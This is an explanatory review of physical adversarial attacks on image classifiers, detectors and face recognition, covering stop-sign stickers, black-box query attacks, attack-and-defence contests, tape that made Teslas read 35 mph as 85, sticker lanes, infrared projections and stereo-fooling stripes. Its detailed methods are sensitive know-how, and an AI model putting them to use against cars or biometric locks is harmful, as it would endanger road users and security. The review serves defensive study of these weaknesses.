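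The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. Colours far from any printable colour raise the score, so the search avoids them.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the signs on two networks they had built, one for American signs and one trained mainly on German ones. In the laboratory, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the network read a clean sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered sign the label they had chosen. For the road test, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth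 frame.

| Alteration | Chosen label | Success from 15 positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign (American network) | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign (American network) | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti lettering on a stop sign (American network) | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Changed arrow on a right-turn sign (American network) | Stop | 73.33% | Not reported |
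| Abstract stickers on a stop sign (German network) | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. When the model viewed the abstract stickers from 5 feet away at 15 degrees, it gave the speed limit a probability of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30. The graffiti lettering failed in five positions, all within 10 feet, where a car would get its last and clearest look at the sign.

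The method also left out a step that a car must do itself, because a person cropped each picture to the sign before it went to the network. When the team used partly random crops instead, the abstract stickers made the American network give the chosen label in 70% of cases and some wrong label in 90%. For the German network, the figures were 60% and 100%. These tests covered only the models, which were small networks whose weights the attackers had, so the results alone are little evidence about cars on sale.

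### From a classifier to a detector

The Illinois group addressed the cropping in October 2017. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the RP2 signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They suggested that close cropping and resizing had removed most of the effects of distance and angle before the classifier received the image. A detector has to locate the sign, and its box is never exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. It also processes the surroundings and usually more detail. The RP2 classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64.

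This was a fair objection to calling RP2 an attack on a car's vision, but much weaker evidence that detectors were safe, because nobody had computed those stickers for a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry used frames from 12 videos of stop signs to compute patterns that minimised Faster R-CNN's average score for the sign. The patterns reliably hid the sign or changed its label when inserted digitally into new videos, and they also worked on YOLO. Two of the three patterns fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally when printed and stuck to a real sign. The third was far more garish and worked better, perhaps partly because a tree behind the sign gave poor contrast. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended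 RP2 to a version of YOLO. Its posters and stickers could hide objects from up to 30 feet away, indoors and outdoors, but the work left moving vehicles as an open question.

The Illinois group was therefore right that movement defeats a pattern computed for one view. A pattern computed over many views still works despite movement, but it had to be large and obvious to fool a detector.

### Attacking without the model

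All the methods above require the model's gradients. An attacker who can't extract the model can compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model, estimate the gradients from the target's scores, or search using only the target's final decisions. These black-box methods differ greatly in how often the attacker must query the device (give it an input and record the output).

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model while the input is being computed, only a test of the finished input. Kurakin and colleagues showed that a phone app misread printed pictures computed without access to its model. But transferred examples are usually weaker than those computed with full access to the target, known as white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' most resistant network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly under white-box attack and 64% under transfer attack.

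Goodfellow and colleagues found an exception in a network they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. It misread 17.9% of the one-step examples computed on its own weights, but 19.6% of those computed on an ordinary network. The worst input within the limit must be at least as effective as a transferred one, so the one-step white-box test had failed to find the worst inputs. A tester who sees transferred examples succeed more often should distrust the white-box figure and run a stronger attack.

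Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked a production car whose only available output was its final reading of a sign. They computed adversarial speed signs on their own classifier, which took one to four minutes each, and relied on them transferring to the car. They initially expected fewer than 5% to work. If each sign had an independent 5% chance, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get one success, and 45 for a 90% chance of at least one. However, the team reported consistently fooling the car in drive-by tests.

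If the device reveals a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and measuring how much the score changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Ten steps of the iterated attack take about 30,000 queries. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, a single gradient takes about 268,000 queries.

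Attackers avoid most of these queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern and comparing the model's scores with the pattern added and with it subtracted. Fifty patterns take 100 queries and give a rough gradient for an image of any size, although a rougher gradient means more steps. Attackers can also skip the gradient, try random changes and keep those that help, using one query per attempt. Physical attacks can need even fewer queries. Ji and colleagues mention attacks that use an ordinary sticker and search only for its position and rotation, which are just three numbers.

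When an attacker can see only the model's label, a small change to the input usually leaves that label the same. The attacker therefore starts from an input that the model already misreads and searches between it and the original for the boundary where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point, uses the resulting labels to estimate the boundary's direction, and moves along it to an input closer to the original. If each round takes 100 such trials and ten halvings, 50 rounds take 5,500 queries. The real number depends on the model and on how small the final change has to be.

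These numbers of queries are manageable when the software answers in milliseconds. At one query per second, 5,500 queries take an hour and a half and 30,000 take more than eight hours. Every physical query also needs a new print or a screen in front of the camera. A lock that blocks further attempts after a few failures makes such a search impossible, unless attackers can run it on their own device, as Tencent Keen Security Lab did with its Tesla.

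### What has become cheaper, and what still fails to transfer

Better sampling has made robust patterns easier to compute. An earlier method for traffic signs chose all its random transformations before it began, and needed many of them to produce a robust sign. Morgulis and colleagues draw a few new ones at each step, so the search covers far more conditions in total. They also penalise any colour other than grey, which makes the changes to a black and white speed sign look more like wear or sun damage.

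Ji and colleagues train a second network to generate patches that follow the edge of the sign and leave the number or arrow uncovered. They penalise colours and textures that do not match the background. In the best case, they report a 90% success rate with a limited number of queries, and they say that the patches transfer well between models and still work when printed. They targeted classifiers that label a sign, so the problem of boxes that the Illinois group raised in 2017 remains open.

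Extraction has probably helped attackers more than any improvement in transfer. Attacks computed on the phone-app models that Zhou and colleagues extracted and converted worked far better than attacks computed on surrogates. If the maker has left the model readable, an attacker has little reason to use a surrogate, with its uncertain results, or another black-box method, which can take thousands of queries.

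## Contests in which teams attack and defend models

A claim that a model is easy to fool means little unless it states how far an attacker may change the input, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success. A contest sets these rules in advance for every team and the organisers score the results, so methods usually reported under different conditions can be compared.

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised an influential contest of this kind for the NIPS conference in 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Teams in the non-targeted track submitted programs that altered photographs to make a classifier give any wrong label, while teams in the targeted track had to make it give a specified one. Teams in the defence track submitted classifiers that had to label altered photographs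 correctly. The organisers then ran the attacks against the defences. Attackers could not see the defenders' programs, so they had to rely on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool others. The organisers kept the 5,000 photographs for the final test secret so that nobody could tune a program to them.

### CAAD and its time limit

GeekPwn, a hacker contest run by the security company KEEN, reused these rules in 2018 for its Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). Nearly a hundred teams competed online for a total of $100,000, according to GeekPwn (2018). *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes two important changes to the rules. The largest permitted change to a pixel rose from 16 to 32 on a scale of 255, and the time limit fell from five seconds per image to one, on a faster processor. Kurakin's experiments had shown that people can notice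 noise of this strength, so CAAD did not test invisible changes, although GeekPwn's announcement described adversarial changes as imperceptible.

Sharma's team won both attack tracks with a method they chose largely because of the time limit. The 2017 winner had attacked several models at once with repeated gradient steps, each of which kept part of the direction of the steps before it. Sharma's team had to cut this method from ten steps to seven to meet the new limit, and the shortened version ranked only seventh in the development round. They replaced it with an adversarial transformation network, a neural network trained to turn any photograph into an adversarial example. Training such a network is slow, but the time limit applied only to the finished program. The team took a network trained for changes of up to 16 and doubled its output to reach 32. In their own tests, it fooled the best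 defence of 2017 on 100% of images, compared with 69.9% for the shortened 2017 attack. The runner-up's report, also called *CAAD 2018* (2018), describes an attack of the same type.

The team had no trained network for the targeted track, so it went back to gradient steps. The table shows how often three models gave the attacker's chosen label in the team's tests on 1,000 images.

| Targeted attack | Ordinary classifier that the attacker had not used | Best defence of 2017 | Second-best defence of 2017 |
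|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 winner, 10 steps | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing, 10 steps | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothed gradients, 10 steps | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both, 10 steps | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With random resizing, 1,000 steps | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |

The contest allowed about ten steps, and within that limit, blurring the gradient before each step made the biggest difference. Sharma and colleagues, who entered a version of the combined method, say nobody understands well why blurring helps. With 1,000 steps, random resizing alone did better against all three models. The contest therefore identified a good attack for someone with one second per image, but an attacker preparing a single sticker for a road sign can take days.

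The team's defence shows how closely an entry can fit its contest. It kept only the two most significant bits of each colour value, which sorts the 256 possible levels into four bands of 64. Sharma and colleagues expected this to remove any change of up to 32, but a value in the upper half of a band still moves into the next band when an attacker adds 32. Against their own attack network, the defence labelled 2% of images correctly. Adding random noise raised this to 23.8%. The attack caused classifiers to label most pictures "jigsaw puzzle", so the team made the defence give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", and accuracy rose to 42%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this gain depended on perfect knowledge of the attack. The change also left the defence unable to recognise an actual jigsaw puzzle, but it still came third.

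A team from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University won the defence track with a more general method. It trained its networks on adversarial examples and added blocks that remove noise inside the network. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) reports that this entry was far ahead of the runner-up and uses it as a target for newer attacks.

Sharma and colleagues note that the two best defences of 2017 resisted the transferred attacks in the contest but not later white-box attacks, in which the attacker has a copy of the defended model. The white-box result matters more for phones and cars, because an attacker may be able to extract the model.

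### Live rounds in Las Vegas and Shanghai

CAAD also had a live version, in which teams attacked one another's defences. Six teams took part at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2018. According to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018), the teams faced randomly matched opponents, and TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won ahead of NorthWestSec and YYZZ.

NorthWestSec explained its preparation in a talk, GeekPwn's *How to Leverage the Open Source Information*. Each team could submit only one defence, which had to classify each image within a time limit. The rules did not restrict the type or number of attacks, so the team collected the strongest ones it could find in public code and paid little attention to speed. This was a mistake, because the attacks ran so slowly that the team had time for only one or two in each round.

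NorthWestSec's defence ran two of the best 2017 defences and compared their labels. If they disagreed, the program returned zero or a random label. The team counted an attack as successful only when the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, and by that measure a random label is a good defence. A door lock could similarly stay shut when the labels disagree, but a car can't replace a doubtful speed limit with a random one. In the team's own tests, six strong attacks almost never succeeded against the finished defence, but it still lost points in the contest.

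The live final in Shanghai that October included a commercial target. The winning team, IYSWIM, altered a picture of the event's host, Jiang Changjian, so that Amazon's celebrity recognition service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. This result is better evidence about products than one on a public research model, but GeekPwn reports only one success and gives no failure rate.

### A pasted face in MLSEC 2022

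The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began in 2019 at DEF CON's AI Village, where contestants attacked malware detectors. It added phishing detection in 2021 and face recognition in 2022, as SoS-VO's *Hackers Compete To Confound Facial Recognition* reports. In the face track's fictional scenario, an internet company wanted to replace its users' passwords with their faces.

Entrants received photographs of ten celebrities and had to make the model recognise each person as each of the other nine, which gives 90 attacks. They could submit pictures to the model online but could not inspect it. Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* defines the two scores they received for each picture, both between 0 and 1. Confidence measured how strongly the model matched the picture to the target person. Stealthiness measured how similar the picture was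 to the original photograph. An attack succeeded if the target was the model's top match and stealthiness was at least 0.5. The organisers ranked entrants by total confidence and used stealthiness only to break ties.

In *Face Pasting Attack*, Bunzel and Graner (2022) describe a very simple entry. They cut out the target's face and pasted it into the other person's photograph. A search program then adjusted seven numbers: two for position, two for size, one for rotation and two for transparency. After each query, it used all the scores so far to estimate which settings to try next. It needed only 7.7 queries on average to find a successful picture, or about 690 for all 90 attacks. For the final scores, the researchers allowed 200 queries per attack.

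The position of the pasted face mattered most. Pasting it over the original face gave high confidence but often changed the picture too much. The researchers could instead paste it at the edge of the picture, even with about half of it cut off, and still get high confidence, with a stealthiness score near 1. They suspect that the score considered only the area near the original face. The system also located and cropped a face before recognising it. If it cropped the pasted face, the recognition model identified that face correctly, and the mistake was accepting a photograph with two faces.

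Bunzel and Graner also tried a standard gradient attack, computed on a surrogate model and limited to the same stealthiness. It failed, with an average confidence of 0.0037. Another entrant, Jérôme Rony, made a surrogate attack work by averaging over many possible crops at every step, so that the pattern would survive whichever crop the system chose. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) gives the final scores, each out of 90.

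| Place | Entrant | Method | Confidence | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | Pasting and blending, then small changes to square regions | 89.999912 | 54.27 |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | Gradient attack on several surrogate models | 89.999494 | 48.72 |
| 3 | Bunzel and Graner | Pasting | 89.998329 | 57.69 |
| 4 | Jérôme Rony | Gradient attack on a surrogate model, averaged over crops | 89.984533 | 61.05 |
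| 6 | Ryan Reeves | Face swapping and blending | 89.029803 | 52.79 |

Average confidence decided the order of the first four entries, but practically nothing separated them, as even Rony in fourth place averaged above 0.9998. Meinke spent several hours on an improvement of 0.0005%. If stealthiness had been the main score, Rony would have beaten the three entrants above him. According to Adversa AI, he was also the only entrant who did not try to combine two pictures.

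Pasting did well under the contest's rules because the threshold of 0.5 allowed large changes, no person looked at the pictures, and the model returned an exact confidence after every attempt, which a phone or lock would not normally do. Bunzel and Graner suggest testing systems that return only the top label.

Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI, drew a much broader conclusion, that face recognition "cannot resist evasion attacks". The contest covered one specially built model that recognized ten people. The company's claim that adversarial examples gave better overall results than presentation attacks also goes beyond the contest, because entrants submitted image files and did not hold anything in front of a camera.

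### Driving contests, from detector scores to crashes

China's Artificial Intelligence Security Competition had separate tracks for driving, face recognition and deepfakes. Its organisers included Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese emergency response team for industrial control systems, and the company RealAI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

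According to an AI-generated summary of Dong and colleagues' report, the driving track used videos from the open driving simulator CARLA, and the top teams computed adversarial patches to fool the object detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. These detectors are later versions or relatives of those in the 2017 stop sign dispute. The leading face entries also used patches, on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public research collection. Someone could print such a patch, but tests on simulated videos and stored photographs show only that the patches fool the models themselves.

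The AutoDriving contest, held alongside DEF CON in 2021, came closer to testing for system-level success. Players could place false road markings or feed false sensor signals to a simulated car. In simulator challenges, they scored when the car crashed or broke a traffic rule. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that more than 100 teams took part. Later editions added forensic challenges, in which players investigated an incident, and challenges in which they detected false sensor signals.

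The choice between these scores can change the result. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking that grew out of an annual driving competition. Some patches made the neural network issue false commands to stop or steer, but in some programs the ordinary control software or GPS-based rules overrode them. A contest that scored only the network would have counted these attacks as successes. Detector scores remain attractive because a computer can calculate them quickly for many images. SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks*, for example, ranks attacks on perception by the detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds and labels objects.

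### Face contests that test only the defence

In some biometric contests, the organisers supply the attacks and the teams try to detect them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has run contests in detecting presentation attacks since 2019, and *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) summarises the earlier rounds. The 2020 contest tested whether detectors work equally well across ethnic groups. It drew 340 teams in its development phase, but only 19 entries reached the two finals. Later rounds covered realistic three-dimensional masks and distant faces in surveillance footage. These contests use artefacts shown to a camera, so they are more relevant to a door lock than contests that use altered files.

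In 2025, the Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra organised a contest on digital attacks, which Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. Teams had to build a program that distinguishes altered face images from clean ones in one track, and a recognition model that still matches faces correctly after an attack in the other. They trained their systems on examples of ten attack methods, all computed on a public face recognition model that was not part of the evaluation.

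The hidden test used four methods, three of them new to the teams. It contained 44,000 attempts to prevent a match and 220,000 attempts to pass as someone else. The new methods were a sensible precaution against the sort of tuning that produced the jigsaw puzzle rule. However, two of them were a grid of black lines over the face and a crude alteration of the most significant bits. These test a model's tolerance of damaged pictures more than its resistance to an intelligent attacker. The attacks were also fixed before the defences arrived, so no attacker could adapt to a particular defence.

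Only ten teams asked for the data, and the organisers selected five to publish their results. Biometric Update's *Youverse run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low tech attacks* (2025) states the main outcome in its headline, and the black grid and the altered bits would both count as low-tech attacks. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026) announces a Chinese student contest with a wider scope. It covers backdoors, poisoned training data and the theft of private information, in settings from finance and medicine to low-altitude aviation, and does not centre on any one kind of device.

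### The organisers' case

Organisers mostly argue that contests speed up research and make people aware of the problem. The evidence for faster research is fairly good. NIPS required teams to release their code, so every CAAD entrant could start from the previous year's best attacks and defences. Within a year, Sharma's team had built an attack that defeated the best 2017 defence on every test image, although being allowed to change the images more also helped. The 2025 organisers released their data and attack software for the same purpose.

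There is less evidence that the contests raise awareness. Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems* reports that Zoltan Balazs of the security company CUJO AI, one of the MLSEC organisers, hoped the contest would spread knowledge of weaknesses in face biometrics. A computer mistaking a celebrity for someone else makes a memorable demonstration, but none of these organisers measured whether any manufacturer changed a product afterwards.

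CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022) required contestants to publish their methods. Outsiders can therefore read how Bunzel and Graner got high stealthiness scores for pictures that had obviously changed, and the next organiser can correct how stealthiness is scored.

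## Signs, road markings and images that mislead a car's cameras

Most contest entries reached the model as image files, but an attacker on a road has to change the scene itself by altering a sign, sticking something on the road, or projecting an image onto a surface. These changes affect different parts of the car's software, so a check that stops one may not stop another. The experiments from before 2025 used the cars and software of their time, and their success rates do not apply to cars on sale today.

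### Printed speed signs on a test track

In 2019 Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car electronics supplier Harman, set out to fool a production car whose model they could not inspect. Its sign recognition worked only while the car was moving, so they could not try out candidate signs on it indoors. Instead, they showed the signs on a television, photographed them from various positions, and gave the photographs to a second classifier that they had not used to compute the signs. Each sign got a score:

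score = (views in which the classifier read the normal sign correctly but misread the altered one) / (views in which it read the normal sign correctly)

As in the RP2 tests on stop signs, positions from which the classifier misread even the normal sign do not count toward a sign's score. The team tested about 1,500 signs this way, kept roughly 100 that scored above 0.9, and picked a smaller set by hand for printing.

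They placed altered and normal signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight. They read the car's decisions from its internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The altered signs on the track had already passed the screening, so the share among all 1,500 could be much lower.

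The team counted an attack as a success if the car reported the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, an effect they could not explain. They counted no reaction as a failure, since ignoring a doubtful sign is a valid defence, but an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit would count that as a success. The team did not name the car, so outsiders cannot tell whether its maker has changed the system since.

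### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X and published the results in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). McAfee first reproduced published attacks on sign classifiers. A few pieces of tape made its own classifier read a stop sign as an added-lane sign, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. McAfee then tested the EyeQ3, a commercial camera system made by Mobileye, whose cameras were in some 40 million vehicles.

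In this black-box attack, the researchers started with four stickers on a 35 mph sign and ended with one short strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The camera read the sign as 85 mph. *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that the cruise control then accelerated the car towards that speed until the driver braked. The attack therefore succeeded at the system level, which the Harman team had not tested for.

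Press accounts disagree about how fast the cars went. According to MIT Technology Review, both sped up by 50 mph, while Tangermann, in *Cruise Uncontrolled*, writes that they drove at up to 50 mph in a 35 mph zone. A top speed of 50 mph fits better with a driver who intervened. The reported 50 mph increase may come from the difference between the two speed limits, which is also 50 mph.

The attack worked only on cars with Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware. The researchers also had to repeat a certain sequence of switching on a driver-assistance function and encountering the altered sign (Fortune, 2020). Steve Povolny of McAfee thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars became truly autonomous.

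Mobileye replied that it did not consider this an adversarial attack, because such a sign could confuse a human too. It added that the camera was not meant to support fully autonomous driving by itself. A driver might misread the 3 at a glance, but few would then accelerate to 85 mph on a road where everyone else is doing 35, because drivers know roughly what limit to expect. The cruise control lacked this kind of plausibility check.

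Map data can provide a check on the speed limit a camera reads, and Fortune reported that manufacturers were adding it. A car could, for example, obey a lower limit at once but speed up only if the map also shows the higher limit. That would stop McAfee's attack while still letting the car obey reduced limits at roadworks. A forged low limit would still make the car slow down for no reason.

### Patterns around the edge of a sign

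Tape across the number on a road sign is easy to see. In 2025, Ji and colleagues designed edge patches that leave the number or arrow uncovered and cover less than a tenth of the picture on average. These patches can still affect a classifier's result because it uses the sign's outline as well as its content.

In a small physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away, and cropped the photographs before giving them to the models. The patches worked in 78.3% of cases on the classifier used to compute them, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. The success rate fell with distance. The researchers suspect that the small prints were partly responsible, which is plausible, but it leaves unclear how well the patches would work on a full-size sign 20 metres from a car. All four models read the unaltered signs correctly under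 the same conditions, so the patches caused the errors.

The experiments involved no car or commercial system, so there was no manufacturer to respond. The team tested no defence against the patches, but training a classifier to rely on the middle of the sign would at least make the rim less useful to an attacker.

### Generated pictures that a car takes for signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign where people see a logo or street art. The attacks covered so far start from a real sign, but this picture could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker doesn't have to touch any road sign.

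The DiffSign attack uses a text-to-image model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. In each round, the attack runs a sign detector on the picture and adjusts the generation to raise the detector's confidence that the picture shows the chosen sign. A second term in the calculation pushes the picture away from features people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". Without the detector's guidance, the pictures worked less than 1% of the time. They worked well without the second term, but often contained the word "STOP".

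Text-to-image models reproduce some signs better than others. The basic method succeeded in 82.2% of digital tests with the stop sign, but in only 14.6% with a Chinese speed limit sign. Adding a description of the sign's style to the prompt raised the success rate for the speed limit sign to 82.5%.

Ma and colleagues then tested two production cars from unnamed leading brands, without access to the cars' machine-learning models. The pictures were meant to make the cars detect a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, the team drove past each picture ten times per scenario, with the picture either in front of the car or to the side. After each run they drove away and cleared the car's stored signs so that they would not count one success several times. A passenger watching the displays saw the false sign in 97% of the runs, of which there were probably a few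 dozen.

The team did not test whether either car braked. In a simulator, a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for pictures made by earlier methods. This was mainly because the detector recognised the false sign from as far as 30 metres, but one of the older pictures only from about 15, which left the simulated car too little time to respond. Some patterns also transfer poorly to other detectors. That older picture succeeded 98.6% of the time against the detector its makers had used, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time against seven others.

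The attack exploits the fact that people recognise a stop sign mostly by its text, while the detector relies more on shape and colour. When the researchers left the text out of a generated stop sign, only 19% of human participants still recognised it, but the detector recognised it 82% of the time. Leaving out the octagonal shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest training detectors to give more weight to the text, which would force an attacker to include readable text, making the image recognisable to people.

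Existing defences did less well. NutNet, which looks for regions that differ statistically from ordinary images, cut the attack's success to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard kept 97% of real signs but let 83% of the attacks through. The disguise is also imperfect. Of 121 people, 21% mistook the pictures for real signs, and only 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life. The researchers withheld the brand names for responsible disclosure and report no reply from the makers.

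### Near-infrared light on a sign

Camera sensors can detect some infrared light that people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used this to project an infrared pattern of squares onto a sign. Earlier infrared attacks could cause a model to give a wrong answer, but this one also let the attacker choose the wrong answer, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign.

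The search needed only the scores a classifier returned for each attempt. To make the pattern robust, the team averaged over changes in angle, distance, brightness and alignment, similar to what Athalye's group had done for printed objects. Patterns computed on one classifier fooled others in roughly 56% to 77% of digital tests. An attacker without access to a car's scores would have to rely on this transfer between classifiers.

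In the physical tests, a camera stood 4 to 9 metres from the sign, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all positions. The team then mounted the camera behind a car's windscreen and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. Depending on the attack's goal, the models gave the result it intended in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h. The tests used research models and did not involve the car's own driver assistance.

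Ambient light is the main limit on the attack. In the simulations, it succeeded less often as the surroundings got brighter, because daylight makes the pattern harder to see. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, typical of an overcast day, while direct sunshine is many times brighter.

The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter, which would remove the pattern completely. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many carmakers leave filters out because they cost money and make the camera worse at night. They also consider maps an unreliable safeguard because map data is often missing or out of date, and they expect a car to brake if a sign and the map disagree. They did not test this on a car.

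The team proposes a software defence that counts the separate shapes on a sign. The projected squares add many edges, so a sign with too many shapes is suspicious. With a stationary camera, this cut the attack's success rate to about 2%. In a moving car, where the sign was often small and blurred, 25.3% of attacks still succeeded. Smoothing the image or training on adversarial examples did much worse, leaving the success rate above 60% in digital tests. An attacker who knew about the check could try using fewer, larger squares. The researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi, but report no replies.

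### Stickers and dirt on the road

Lane markings guide a car's steering continuously, unlike a sign, which affects the car once. In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab examined how a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1 recognised lanes. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the lab computed misleading inputs for lane recognition using the same access and optimisation algorithm as for the wipers.

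Making the car miss a real lane was much harder than making it see one that did not exist. The lab judged the system to have "good robustness" against attempts to hide a lane, and Morgulis and colleagues describe the blurring that could do so as aggressive. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that three inconspicuous stickers were enough to create a false lane, and suggests that both results have the same cause. Tesla presumably trained the network to recognize broken and partly covered lines so that it would cope with worn roads, and this ability to complete a line from fragments may also make it see a line in a few stickers.

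The lab reports that the stickers led the car into the oncoming lane, and it published a video. Morgulis and colleagues wrote the same year that nobody had yet shown the false lane in real driving conditions. The lab's account is better evidence of what the car did because the lab ran the test. But we can't infer from a demonstration how often the attack would succeed, or how the car would have behaved at other speeds or among other traffic.

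The lab argued that a car on an ordinary road needs to recognise an oncoming lane. This is the most direct countermeasure, because the car could then ignore a false line across the middle of the road, whatever caused the error. Map data or the paths of other vehicles could provide a similar check.

Tesla praised the work but paid no reward for it. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company did not consider the scenario realistic and expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes. That answer depends on an attentive driver, so it is less reassuring for a car that is supposed to drive itself. It also does not explain why the stickers misled the software.

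Researchers from the lab later returned to the problem with university colleagues. Slides by Ju (2024) on their paper describe the weakness in Tesla's lane detection as over-sensitivity to subtle stickers. Because the lab was involved again, this work is not an independent replication.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, attacked automated lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, with a patch disguised as dirt on the road surface. Unlike an altered sign, the patch must keep working as the car drifts and its camera sees the pattern from new positions, or the car will steer back. A test on a fixed recording cannot reproduce this, because the recorded car does not respond to the patch.

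### Images that appear only briefly

A projected or displayed image can disappear before anyone looks at it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called such images phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS* and used them against driver-assistance systems. Zimmer and colleagues describe the attack as projecting an image too briefly for people to detect.

If an image is shown for a tenth of a second, a camera that takes 30 pictures per second captures it in about three pictures. Tracking software may discard an image that appears so briefly, but a car that stores the signs it reads may keep displaying a false speed limit long after the image has gone.

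One countermeasure is to require that a sign stay visible for some minimum time, though at high speed a real sign may also be visible only briefly. Another is to measure depth. A pedestrian projected onto the road is flat, so a distance sensor should detect only the road surface there. Depth is less helpful for a sign shown on a roadside screen, because real signs are flat too.

### Stripes that change the apparent distance

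Some cars and robots measure depth with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, just as a finger in front of the face jumps when one closes each eye in turn. If *B* is the distance between the cameras, *f* the focal length in pixels and *d* the shift in pixels, the distance *Z* to the object is:

*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*

To find the shift *d*, the software has to match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. Stripes make this ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. For example, if the cameras are 0.2 metres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the true shift is 10 pixels, the object is 20 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match equally well, so the software could place the object at 40 or 13.3 metres instead.

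The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities exploited this ambiguity. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough, and an ordinary fence can cause the same error without any attacker.

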